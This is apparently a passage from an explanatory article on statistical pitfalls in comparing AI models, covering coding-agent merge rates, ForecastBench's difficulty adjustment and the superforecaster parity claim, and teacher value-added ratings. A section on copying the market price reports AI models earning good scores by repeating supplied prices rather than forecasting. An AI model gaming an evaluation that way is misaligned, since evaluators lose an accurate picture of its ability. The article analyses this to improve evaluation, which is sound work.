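Yu and colleagues then compared requests from the same agent in the same repository, and Devin's difference almost vanished. Copilot's remained large, but many of its requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts with a single commit. The difference shrank when they adjusted for the number of commits, and shrank again when they kept only requests with several commits. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, repeated the analysis on 71,677 requests from six agents. The table shows the differences in percentage points:

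| Comparison | Copilot, first dataset | Copilot, larger dataset | Devin, first dataset | Devin, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the agent's requests | +41.2 | +41.9 | +33.5 | +26.8 |
| Same repository | +36.2 | +35.4 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Same repository, adjusted for number of commits | +24.4 | +24.1 | – | – |
| Same repository, several commits only | +4.8 | −1.1 | – | – |

In the first dataset, the test behind the 4.8 points included only 38 Copilot requests without a co-author, so it could easily have missed a real difference smaller than about 22 points. The −1.1 result from the larger dataset makes a large remaining difference less likely.

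The first row shows a large difference between requests with and without human help for both agents. For Devin, most of that difference seems to reflect which repositories used co-authors. The Copilot result is harder to interpret, because a human co-author may be the reason a request has several commits.

### Controls that remove real effects

If a person turns Copilot's rough draft into a finished change, the extra commits are part of the help, so comparing only pull requests with several commits would remove some of the benefit the analyst wants to measure. If developers abandon some drafts for unrelated reasons, the same control removes a bias. The analyst cannot tell from the merge records how much of each happened.

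Economists call a variable a bad control if the thing under study affects it and adjusting for it distorts the answer. Suppose agents P and Q both get the same 100 tasks. P checks its work and adds a correcting commit on 75 of them, while Q does so on 25. Projects merge 80% of requests with a correction and 40% of those without.

| | With a correction | Without a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
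| P | 60 of 75 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 70% |
| Q | 20 of 25 (80%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 50% |

P's 20-point lead is real because the tasks were identical, but adjusting for the number of commits reduces it to zero. Adjusting for the length of a response, the number of steps an agent takes or the number of follow-up questions a user asks can have the same effect. In schools, last year's test score is a safer control because the school recorded it before the teacher met the class.

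Whether a control is bad depends on the question. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined whether projects are more likely to reject pull requests with misleading descriptions. It adjusted for the number of lines and files changed, which is a reasonable way to separate the effect of the description from that of size. If the same controls were used to compare agents, they would remove any advantage an agent gained by solving problems with smaller changes.

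Russo tested a control that depended on the outcome itself. To find out why requests waited longer in some repositories, he counted the commits other people added to the project while each request was open. This count seemed to explain about 20% of the remaining differences between repositories, but a request that waits longer has more time to accumulate commits. When Russo instead counted commits over a fixed seven days, that count and three other factors together explained only 1.5%.

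Excluding data can have the same effect as a bad control. Pinna and colleagues included only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, from projects with permissive licences. These filters kept 9% of Codex's requests and 44% of Copilot's, and the gap between the two agents fell from 40 points to 10.

Gong and colleagues also used only closed requests and the same licences, but they did not require a review. The gap in their data was about 33 points, so the review requirement seems to account for most of the narrowing. Requiring a review may remove an agent's best work, since a project can merge a simple, correct change without comment. But keeping every request counts changes that developers merged without looking closely. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) adds that Copilot had a notably larger share of requests still open, so dropping those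 changes its rate more than the other agents'.

### A placebo test for prompts

Rothstein ran a placebo test that checked for teachers' "effects" on their pupils' earlier scores, and a similar test could work for AI evaluations. The evaluator runs one frozen reference AI model, R, on the items that system X received and the items that system Y received, with the same settings and grading, then adjusts R's scores for difficulty in the same way as X's and Y's. R's ability is the same on both sets, so a gap too large to be chance between its two adjusted scores suggests that the adjustment has missed something.

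If $R_i$ is the reference model's score on item $i$ and $\hat\delta_i$ is the item's estimated difficulty, the placebo gap is

$$P = \frac{1}{n_X}\sum_{i \in X}(R_i + \hat\delta_i) - \frac{1}{n_Y}\sum_{i \in Y}(R_i + \hat\delta_i)$$

where $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of items. In this invented example, the adjustment treats Y's items as 5 points harder:

| | On X's items | On Y's items | Gap |
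|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, raw scores | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| X and Y, adjusted scores | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| R, raw scores | 68 | 58 | 10 |
| R, adjusted scores | 68 | 63 | 5 |

R's adjusted scores on the two sets should be equal, but they differ by 5 points. If the items that are hard for R are equally hard for X and Y, the adjustment was 5 points too small and Y is really 2 points better than X. With 1,000 pass-or-fail items in each set, the standard error of R's gap is about 2 points, so a 5-point gap is probably not chance. With 100 items in each set, the standard error is about 7 points, and the test could not detect an error of this size.

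The evaluator must estimate difficulty without using R's results, or the test will be too easy to pass. The evaluator could also use R's scores to correct the comparison, but would then need a second reference model to check the corrected result.

Like Rothstein's test, this one can give a false alarm. If R is unusually good at coding and X received more coding items, R's adjusted scores will differ even if the adjustment is right for X and Y. Using several reference models from different developers would make a false alarm less likely.

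The test can also miss a real bias. Running R on a saved prompt does not reproduce the skill of the user who wrote it or the help that user would have given later. In a long conversation, only the opening prompt is unaffected by the first system, because later messages respond to what that system wrote. With pull requests, no project decided whether to merge R's version, so the evaluator would have to grade all the systems' code in some other way, such as with automated tests.

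## Can AI models be compared when they answered no questions in common?

AI models that answered no questions in common can be compared if something links the two sets of questions, such as other models that answered some of each. If other models are the link, the result depends on whether they performed equally well on both sets, which the compared models' own scores cannot show. ForecastBench, a leaderboard for predictions of future events, uses such links to compare AI systems from 2026 with human experts who made forecasts in July 2024.

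### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices and Wikipedia. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. We call that probability the market price, although not every platform uses money.

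Each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$b = (f - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The leaderboard converts the average Brier score, $b$, into the Brier Index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{b})$, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) introduced in March 2026. Higher Brier Index values are better, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 50.

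Scores depend far more on the question than on which model answers it. In a comparison of seven AI models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) puts the share due to question difficulty at 62%. Murphy's own system scored 73.3 on two batches of ForecastBench questions, while Grok 4.20, which had answered only the first batch, scored 70.5. On the questions both had answered, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily have been chance. The other half of the 2.8-point gap came from the second batch being easier.

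When two systems share no questions, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects regression. For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is simply the market's own Brier score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (f - o)^2 - (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the market price on the day forecasts are due. A negative score means the forecast beat the market. Take a person who answered one question in 2024 and an AI model that answered another in 2026, and suppose both events happened:

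| | Market price | Forecast | Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 70% | 0.090 | 0.160 | −0.070 |
| AI model | 90% | 88% | 0.014 | 0.010 | +0.004 |

The AI model has a much better raw score, but the person did better than the market and the AI model did not. One question is weak evidence, though, because the person's adjusted score would have been +0.13 if the first event had not happened.

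The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ability was known. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the results from the institute's methodology report. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores and 0.81 and 0.78 for two other ways of scoring forecasters against a reference. This is good evidence that adjustment improves the ranking of a whole field, but weaker evidence about any single comparison, because a field can be ranked well overall even if the comparison between one distant pair is badly wrong.

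ForecastBench adds new AI models to its main leaderboard after 50 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench Stability Analysis* compares the ranking from each AI model's first days with the ranking from its complete record. According to Dominus, agreement on market questions levels off at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the models in the top quarter after 50 days are also in the top quarter of the complete ranking. The complete record includes the early forecasts, so the agreement looks somewhat better than it is. The analysis also cannot detect a lasting error, such as a faulty link between old and new questions.

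### The link to July 2024

Thirty-nine superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered ForecastBench questions once, in July 2024. The AI models of the time answered the same questions, so Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) could compare the two groups directly in *ForecastBench*. The superforecasters scored clearly better (p < 0.001).

Later AI models had no such direct comparison. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the leaderboard. (These scores have an average difficulty added back, so they look like ordinary Brier scores.) The superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had no questions in common, and the paper describes their relative performance as "fully extrapolated through intermediate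 models".

That description fits the dataset questions. The institute drops AI models from the difficulty estimates when they are more than a year old, so no single AI model can link the July 2024 questions to questions from 2026. The link requires at least two intermediate AI models, one that shares questions with the superforecasters and another that shares questions with both the first model and the newest systems.

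The age limit makes sense because the regression assumes that an AI model's ability stays constant, but the model's knowledge goes out of date. If its forecasts get worse, the regression attributes the decline to harder questions and overrates newer AI models. Suppose each of two intermediate AI models scores 0.005 worse through ageing while it serves as a link. Questions from 2026 would look 0.010 harder than they are, and every new AI model would gain 0.010 on the superforecasters. Dataset questions make up half of the overall score, so the overall error would be 0.005, a quarter of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. However, the questions include the current value of the quantity being forecast, which should slow the ageing.

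Forecasters who answered different market questions can be compared through the market, which has a price for every question. The market serves the same purpose as AI model C in the earlier example with an easy and a hard set. This avoids the chain but assumes that markets were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026 on equally hard questions. The market's Brier score was 0.100 on the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved by August 2026, and 0.077 across all resolved market questions. ForecastBench attributes the whole difference to difficulty. If markets were instead less accurate in 2024, the superforecasters were compared with a weaker benchmark, and their adjusted score overstates their skill.

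### The parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement.

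The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with little data rarely detects a difference of any size.

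Data from Dominus show that the market questions can settle little about how Cassi compares with the superforecasters. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). If the errors in the two scores are independent, Cassi could be anywhere from about 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as GPT-4.5's overall gap behind the superforecasters in 2025.

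The institute acknowledged much of this in its post, warning that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the extrapolation from 2024 "grows less reliable over time". It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected eight days later in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human score is a snapshot from two years earlier. It also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, whereas the company's own forecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which Good Judgment published in April, says that each question had about eight forecasters working under severe time pressure, while even a basic commercial order gets at least 16.

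The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are reasonable objections to calling the result parity with superforecasters at their best. They have little to do with difficulty adjustment, since a comparison on identical questions would have the same problem. The age of the snapshot affects the adjustment mainly by making the link longer.

Giving the 2024 questions to current AI systems would avoid the link. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025) report describes a test of its system on the original 498-question set. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, lists a rerun on old ForecastBench questions in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. The review treats such results as inconclusive because the events have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways later information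 can leak into such a test. Murphy found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the search results that the system kept, even after four layers of protection. The training data of an AI model trained in 2026 may also include reports of the events of 2024.

The cleanest solution is to have people and AI systems answer new questions at the same time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but on 19 November *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post for ForecastBench.

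Metaculus runs direct contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten still beat every individual bot. The people and questions differ from ForecastBench's, but the contest needs no extrapolation, so it is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's own comparison.

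### How a frozen score fell by 4.7 points

In April 2026, Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' published score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

Dominus traced the fall to the way ForecastBench turns adjusted scores into index values. An adjusted score can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root. The leaderboard therefore adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, $C$, before converting:

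$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted score} + C}\right)$$

As more questions resolved, their average difficulty rose by 37%:

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty, $C$ | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Dominus calculated the April value of $C$ from the published index by assuming that the adjusted score had not changed. That assumption is not exactly true, because one more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in July, but the effect is marginal. The August value closely matches the average in the institute's difficulty files.

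Every forecaster gets the same $C$ on any one day, so it doesn't affect that day's ranking. Comparing indexes from different days is a mistake. Cassi's system had an index of 76.6 in August, which looks worse than the superforecasters' 80.3 in April. With April's average difficulty, the same adjusted score would have given Cassi's system an index of 81.5.

The relative size of a gap also depends on $C$. Good Judgment converted the April figures back into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. With August's average difficulty, the same two adjusted scores become 0.060 and 0.079, and the error is only a third larger. The difference between the adjusted scores is about 0.020 in both months, so it is safer to quote. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, describes the index as an interpretable scale from 0% to 100%, so readers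 could easily assume that it stays fixed.

Even the choice between the Brier score and the index affects predictions of when AI would catch up. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through past progress and got March 2027 with Brier scores but May 2027 with the index, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. The institute announced likely parity before either date.

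### Do forecasters gain ground on hard questions?

Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts. When the market's Brier score was one unit higher, forecasters' Brier scores were only 0.674 units higher on average. Dominus concluded that forecasters close about a third of the gap on questions that are hard for the market.

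Part of this calculation is automatic, as Dominus explains. If $b$ is a forecaster's Brier score and $\gamma$ is the market's, then a regression of the adjusted score $b - \gamma$ on $\gamma$ has the slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(b, \gamma)}{\text{Var}(\gamma)} - 1 = 0.674 - 1 = -0.326$$

The −1 appears because $\gamma$ is on both sides of the regression, so only the 0.674 carries any information about forecasters.

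But the 0.674 has a problem too. The market's Brier score depends on what happened, so a question counts as hard when the outcome surprised the market. Anyone less confident than the market will do better on those questions, with or without any insight. Imagine a timid forecaster who moves every market price a third of the way toward 50%. When the market says 90%, this forecaster says 76.7%:

| | Market's Brier score | Timid forecaster's Brier score | Adjusted score |
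|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.010 | 0.054 | +0.044 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.810 | 0.588 | −0.222 |

Between the two rows, the market's score rises by 0.800 and the timid forecaster's by 0.533, which gives a slope of 0.67. The forecaster knows nothing that the market doesn't, and if 90% was the right probability, it scores 0.018 worse than the market on average. A slope of 0.674 therefore doesn't show that forecasters are any better at questions people could have recognised as hard beforehand.

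Dominus also grouped the forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%, which is known in advance. The average forecaster did best against the market where the price was near 50% and worst where it was near 0% or 100%, a difference of 0.035. Timidity could explain much of this as well. If market prices are accurate, the timid forecaster loses nothing when the price is 50% and about 0.028 when it is close to 0% or 100%.

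Whatever the cause, this pattern means adjusted scores still depend on the mix of questions. The same timid forecaster would get a better adjusted score on a set full of uncertain questions than on a set with market prices near 0% or 100%. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full set barely changes their adjusted score, which moves from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. Dominus estimated the correction from the 90 forecasters who were not clearly worse than the market, since strong forecasters' scores depend less on the mix of questions. The superforecasters had more questions with middling prices and fewer near-certain ones, but the effects almost cancelled out. The reweighting accounts only for the market's confidence, so differences in subject or platform could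 still affect the result.

### Copying the market price

On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench gives AI models the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due, and some models mostly repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. GPT-4.5 led the AI models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

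A forecaster who copies the price on the due date gets an adjusted score of exactly zero on every question. The supplied price is older and a little less accurate, so copying it gives about +0.008. Dominus calculated the index values of both strategies for August 2026, which can be set beside the real results:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, no price shown (median) | 51.5 |
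| The same kind of runs, price shown (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench tested AI models on the same questions with and without the price, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference in scores. Without the price, the models were barely better than someone who always says 50%. They came close to a good score when given the price, but would have done better by copying it.

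An adjusted market score therefore measures how much a forecaster improves on the price, and is a poor measure of how well the forecaster could predict events alone. An AI model with no forecasting skill can score near zero by copying the price, but a model that isn't shown the price has to match the market's judgement to get the same score. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 were at or below the score for copying the supplied price.

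Subtracting the market's error does not penalise copying. *Beyond Brier* points out that the subtraction is the same for everyone who answers a question, so forecasters who answered the same questions rank in the same order as they do on raw Brier scores.

The age of the price also affects the score. A system that looks up the latest price would gain 1.3 index points over one that copies the older price it was given, which is more than Cassi's 1.0-point lead over the superforecasters. The superforecasters also saw and used the older prices. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

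Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, and that none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The adjusted score compares forecasters with the market price on the due date, which ForecastBench gave to none of them, so the post is wrong to say that the 442 lost to the price they were shown. An entry that copied the supplied price could be among the 442.

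Before the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

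Comparisons outside ForecastBench are too small to settle whether AI systems or people can reliably beat a market. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times found that an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the market, calculated before the Alaska result was known. There were only 16 races, and Iowa accounts for about 40% of the gap.

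When the market price implies a 2% chance, a careful forecaster working alone will often give a similar probability, so a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. Some systems also search the web and can find prices they weren't given. Murphy instead compared AI systems with a simple program that used market prices for market questions and historical base rates for dataset questions. Only Murphy's own system was significantly better than the program overall, by 3.4 index points. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions could have been due to chance.

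ForecastBench has a second leaderboard, on which AI models get neither market prices nor search tools. In October 2025, the best AI models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year there, compared with 0.015 a year on the main leaderboard, where copying had hidden much of the progress. The institute has told Dominus that it plans to retire the second leaderboard.

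## How stable are adjusted scores over time?

Teachers' value-added ratings change a lot from one year to the next, partly through chance and partly because teachers and classes change. School data can separate chance from real changes, but can't separate changes in the teacher from changes in the class. People who evaluate AI models have an advantage because they can retest a model with fixed weights, which should do equally well on equally hard items each time.

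### How far teachers' ratings move

McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, rated maths teachers in five large Florida school districts over five school years. They excluded teachers with fewer than 15 tested pupils in a year. The correlation between a teacher's ratings in consecutive years was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 in elementary schools and between 0.3 and 0.7 in middle schools. About a third of the teachers rated in the top fifth one year stayed there the next, and about a tenth fell to the bottom fifth. If the ratings were random, both figures would be a fifth.

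Studies elsewhere found similar results. McCaffrey and colleagues cite a study of North Carolina elementary teachers by Goldhaber and Hansen, who found correlations of about 0.5 in maths and 0.3 in reading. In San Diego, Koedel and Betts found that 30% of the teachers in the bottom fifth stayed there the following year, while 31% moved into the top two fifths.

To see what such a correlation means, suppose a teacher's true effect $\theta$ never changes. The ratings in two years are then $\theta + e_1$ and $\theta + e_2$, where the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$. The two ratings have only $\theta$ in common, so

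$$\text{Corr} = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

This is the same formula as the reliability used for shrinkage. The class of 25 in that example had a reliability of 0.61, so ratings from two such classes would correlate at 0.61 even if each teacher was exactly as good in both years. The correlation between a rating and the true effect is the square root of the reliability, which is higher because only the rating contains noise. Ratings with a year-to-year correlation of 0.30 would correlate at 0.55 with the true effect.

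McCaffrey and colleagues also worked out where a teacher in the bottom fifth would be a year later, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve:

| Position next year | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 32% | 56% |
| Second fifth | 24% | 26% |
| Middle fifth | 19% | 12% |
| Fourth fifth | 15% | 5% |
| Top fifth | 10% | 1% |

### Chance, real change and different pupils

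Ratings can move because of luck in individual pupils' scores, because the teacher got better or worse, or because the new class differed in ways the adjustment missed. McCaffrey and colleagues measured the first cause from the standard errors of the ratings. They then split the remaining variation into a part that stayed with the teacher from year to year and a part that did not. These are the shares in two of the districts, calculated from their results for a lagged-score model:

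| | Luck in pupils' scores | Other changes that did not last | Lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dade, elementary | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Dade, middle | 18% | 21% | 61% |
| Hillsborough, elementary | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| Hillsborough, middle | 29% | 28% | 43% |

The middle column combines the other two causes. A teacher's bad year would look the same in the data as a disruptive pupil or a noisy test day. Teachers' experience, qualifications and recent training explained less than 1% of this part in elementary schools and 2% to 7% in middle schools. McCaffrey and colleagues conclude that it appears to reflect true changes in performance, but their method doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The part was larger in elementary schools, where a teacher usually has one class. Middle-school teachers have several, so one difficult class affects their ratings less. One would expect this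 pattern if much of the movement came from the classes.

A stable rating can still be inaccurate. Plain class averages would probably be very stable, because the same teachers tend to get the same kinds of pupils every year. Among Dade's middle-school teachers, ratings from the lagged-score model had a year-to-year correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.37 for a gain-score model with nearly the same sampling error. McCaffrey and colleagues suspect that some of the extra stability came from certain teachers always getting the stronger pupils.

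Averaging several years reduces both kinds of temporary movement. If a single year's rating has stability $S$, meaning the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences, an average of $T$ years has

$$S_T = \frac{T S}{1 + (T-1)S}$$

In the Florida data, stability in elementary schools averaged about 0.45 with two years of scores and 0.55 with three. But a three-year average is slow to reflect real improvement in a teacher.

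The formula also assumes that a teacher's performance varies around a fixed level. If performance drifted instead, ratings four years apart would agree less than ratings one year apart. McCaffrey and colleagues saw signs of drift in some districts. Statistical models without drift generally fitted at least as well, though five years is a short period for detecting it.

### How often do ratings misclassify teachers?

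Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, estimated how often a school system would misjudge elementary teachers when comparing them with the district average. The system could flag a teacher who is actually average, or miss one who is unusually weak or strong. The estimated rate of each error was about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

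A short calculation shows why extra years help so slowly. Suppose the system wants to find teachers who are a distance $D$ below average, and flags anyone whose rating is more than halfway there. If one year's rating has standard error $s$, both error rates after $T$ years are

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{D\sqrt{T}}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. An error rate of 35% with one year implies 25% with three, exactly as in the report. On the same assumptions, reducing both errors to 10% would take 11 years, even if the teacher never changed.

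The share of flags that are wrong can be much higher than 25%. If 20 of 100 teachers are truly weak and 80 are exactly average, the system would flag 15 of the weak teachers and 20 of the average ones with three years of data, so 20 of the 35 flags would be wrong. With one year of data, 28 of 41 would be wrong.

Stacy, Guarino and Wooldridge (2018) found that ratings were less precise, and in most cases less stable from year to year, for teachers whose pupils started with low scores. If noise and temporary variation had been the same for both groups, these teachers' ratings would have been more stable than those of teachers with high-scoring pupils. This implies that lasting differences between teachers are larger in these classrooms but harder to detect. If a school system applies the same cut-offs to all teachers' raw ratings, the extra noise will give these teachers more than their share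 of both undeserved rewards and undeserved penalties.

### Are modest correlations good enough?

Defenders of value-added ratings reply that performance is unstable in most jobs. McCaffrey and colleagues collected correlations from studies of other occupations:

| Occupation and measure | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sewing machine operators, piece-rate earnings | One week | 0.92 |
| The same operators | 23 weeks | 0.55 |
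| Insurance salespeople, value of policies sold | Monthly | 0.22–0.63 |
| University teachers, student ratings | Each semester | 0.38–0.72 |
| Baseball hitters, batting average | Yearly | 0.32–0.48 |

Employers in sales and baseball still use such figures to set pay. A noisy rating can also improve decisions on average. If a district keeps only the teachers rated above some cut-off, it gets $\sqrt{S}$ times the benefit it would get from knowing every teacher's true lasting effect, where $S$ is the rating's stability. The district would get about 55% of the possible gain with a stability of 0.30, and about two thirds with 0.45.

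But the possible gain may be small. McCaffrey and colleagues estimate that keeping only the truly best 60% of teachers would raise the average teacher's effect by about 0.04 SDs of pupils' scores, and they doubt this would improve learning much. Their figure implies that lasting teacher effects have an SD of only about 0.06. If the SD were 0.15, as in the shrinkage example, the gain would be nearly 0.10.

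The average gain also doesn't help a teacher who loses a job by mistake. If one year's ratings have a stability of 0.30 and follow a bell curve, only about 46% of the teachers rated in the bottom fifth truly belong there. With three years of data and a stability of 0.55, the share rises to about 60%. The comparison with baseball shows that such errors are common in working life, but it doesn't make them fairer. It also compares unlike measurements, since a club can count a player's hits directly, whereas a district has to infer a teacher's effect by subtracting pupils' expected scores from their actual scores.

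Whether the ratings are stable enough depends on the decision. A correlation of 0.3 may be enough for choosing which classrooms to visit first, but it is a poor basis for dismissing someone after a single year.

### A frozen AI model as a control

The placebo test for prompts, which runs a frozen AI model on two sets of items, can also check whether adjusted scores are stable over time. An evaluator can save a copy of the model's weights and run it on new items every month with the same settings. If the adjusted score changes, the cause must be chance, a change in the test conditions, or differences between items that the adjustment missed.

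In this invented example, each system answers 5,000 new items in March and another 5,000 in June. The scores are adjusted for estimated difficulty.

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI model 1 | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Frozen AI model 2 | 61 | 57 | −4 |
| Frozen AI model 3 | 55 | 51 | −4 |
| Hosted service | 75 | 74 | −1 |

The three frozen AI models did not change, so their scores probably fell because the June items were about 4 points harder than the adjustment accounted for. That would mean the hosted service improved by about 3 points even though its published score fell. The correction is the same whether the June items were harder by design or by chance.

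With only 500 items in each month, the change in a single frozen AI model's score would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a 4-point fall could easily be due to chance. A fall shared by several frozen AI models is stronger evidence that the items or test conditions changed.

The control has limits. A frozen AI model's knowledge goes out of date, so it can actually get worse at questions about current events, as the ForecastBench comparison showed. If it uses a search tool, the tool can change even though the weights don't. Like the placebo test, the correction assumes that the extra difficulty is the same for every system. That assumption becomes doubtful when the frozen models are several years old and the new items are long agent tasks that they could never do.

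A hosted service can change while its name stays the same. The provider may replace the weights, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each request or compress the AI model to make it cheaper to run. To check whether the service in the table changed, the evaluator could give it the March items again in June. A higher score on those items would suggest that the service had changed, provided nobody had published them in the meantime. Scores for a hosted service therefore need dates, and a long-running comparison needs at least one AI model that the evaluator can store and run.

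### Choosing items for each checkpoint

Checkpoints, unlike frozen AI models, are supposed to change, so a developer wants to see steady improvement without mistaking noise for progress or a setback. Difficulty adjustment can help, but *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that the choice of items has a larger effect on how smooth the results are.

The method begins with the two-parameter formula from item response theory, fitted separately to six benchmarks. The results of 102 other AI models supply each item's difficulty $b$ and slope $a$, which then stay fixed. Every checkpoint starts with the same item. After each answer, the program estimates the checkpoint's ability $\theta$ again and picks the unused item with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow down that estimate:

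$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

For a given slope, an item provides the most information when the checkpoint has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. An item with a slope of 2 provides 1 unit of information when its difficulty equals the checkpoint's ability, but only about 0.07 when its difficulty is two units higher, so one well-matched item provides as much information as about 14 of the harder ones. The next item is usually easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one, until the checkpoint has answered a set number of items.

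The experiments covered the pretraining of six AI models with public checkpoints: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Each run supplied 61 to 94 checkpoints. Neither these models nor any close relatives were used to set the item difficulties.

The paper judged stability by total variation. If $x_t$ is the score of checkpoint $t$ out of $n$, then

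$$\text{TV} = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |x_{t+1} - x_t|}{|x_n - x_1|}$$

Total variation is just above 1 for a score that only rises, and zigzags increase it. For example, if accuracy rises by 20 points over 80 checkpoints and the total variation is 19, the score typically moves nearly 5 points up or down at each step, although the trend is only a quarter of a point per step.

To judge validity, the paper checked whether a result on one benchmark predicted the ranking on another that tests a similar skill, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU for knowledge and reasoning. The distance between the two ranks should be small. The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with two simpler methods that use random items. Lower is better throughout:

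| | Items | Accuracy, random items | Estimated ability, random items | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
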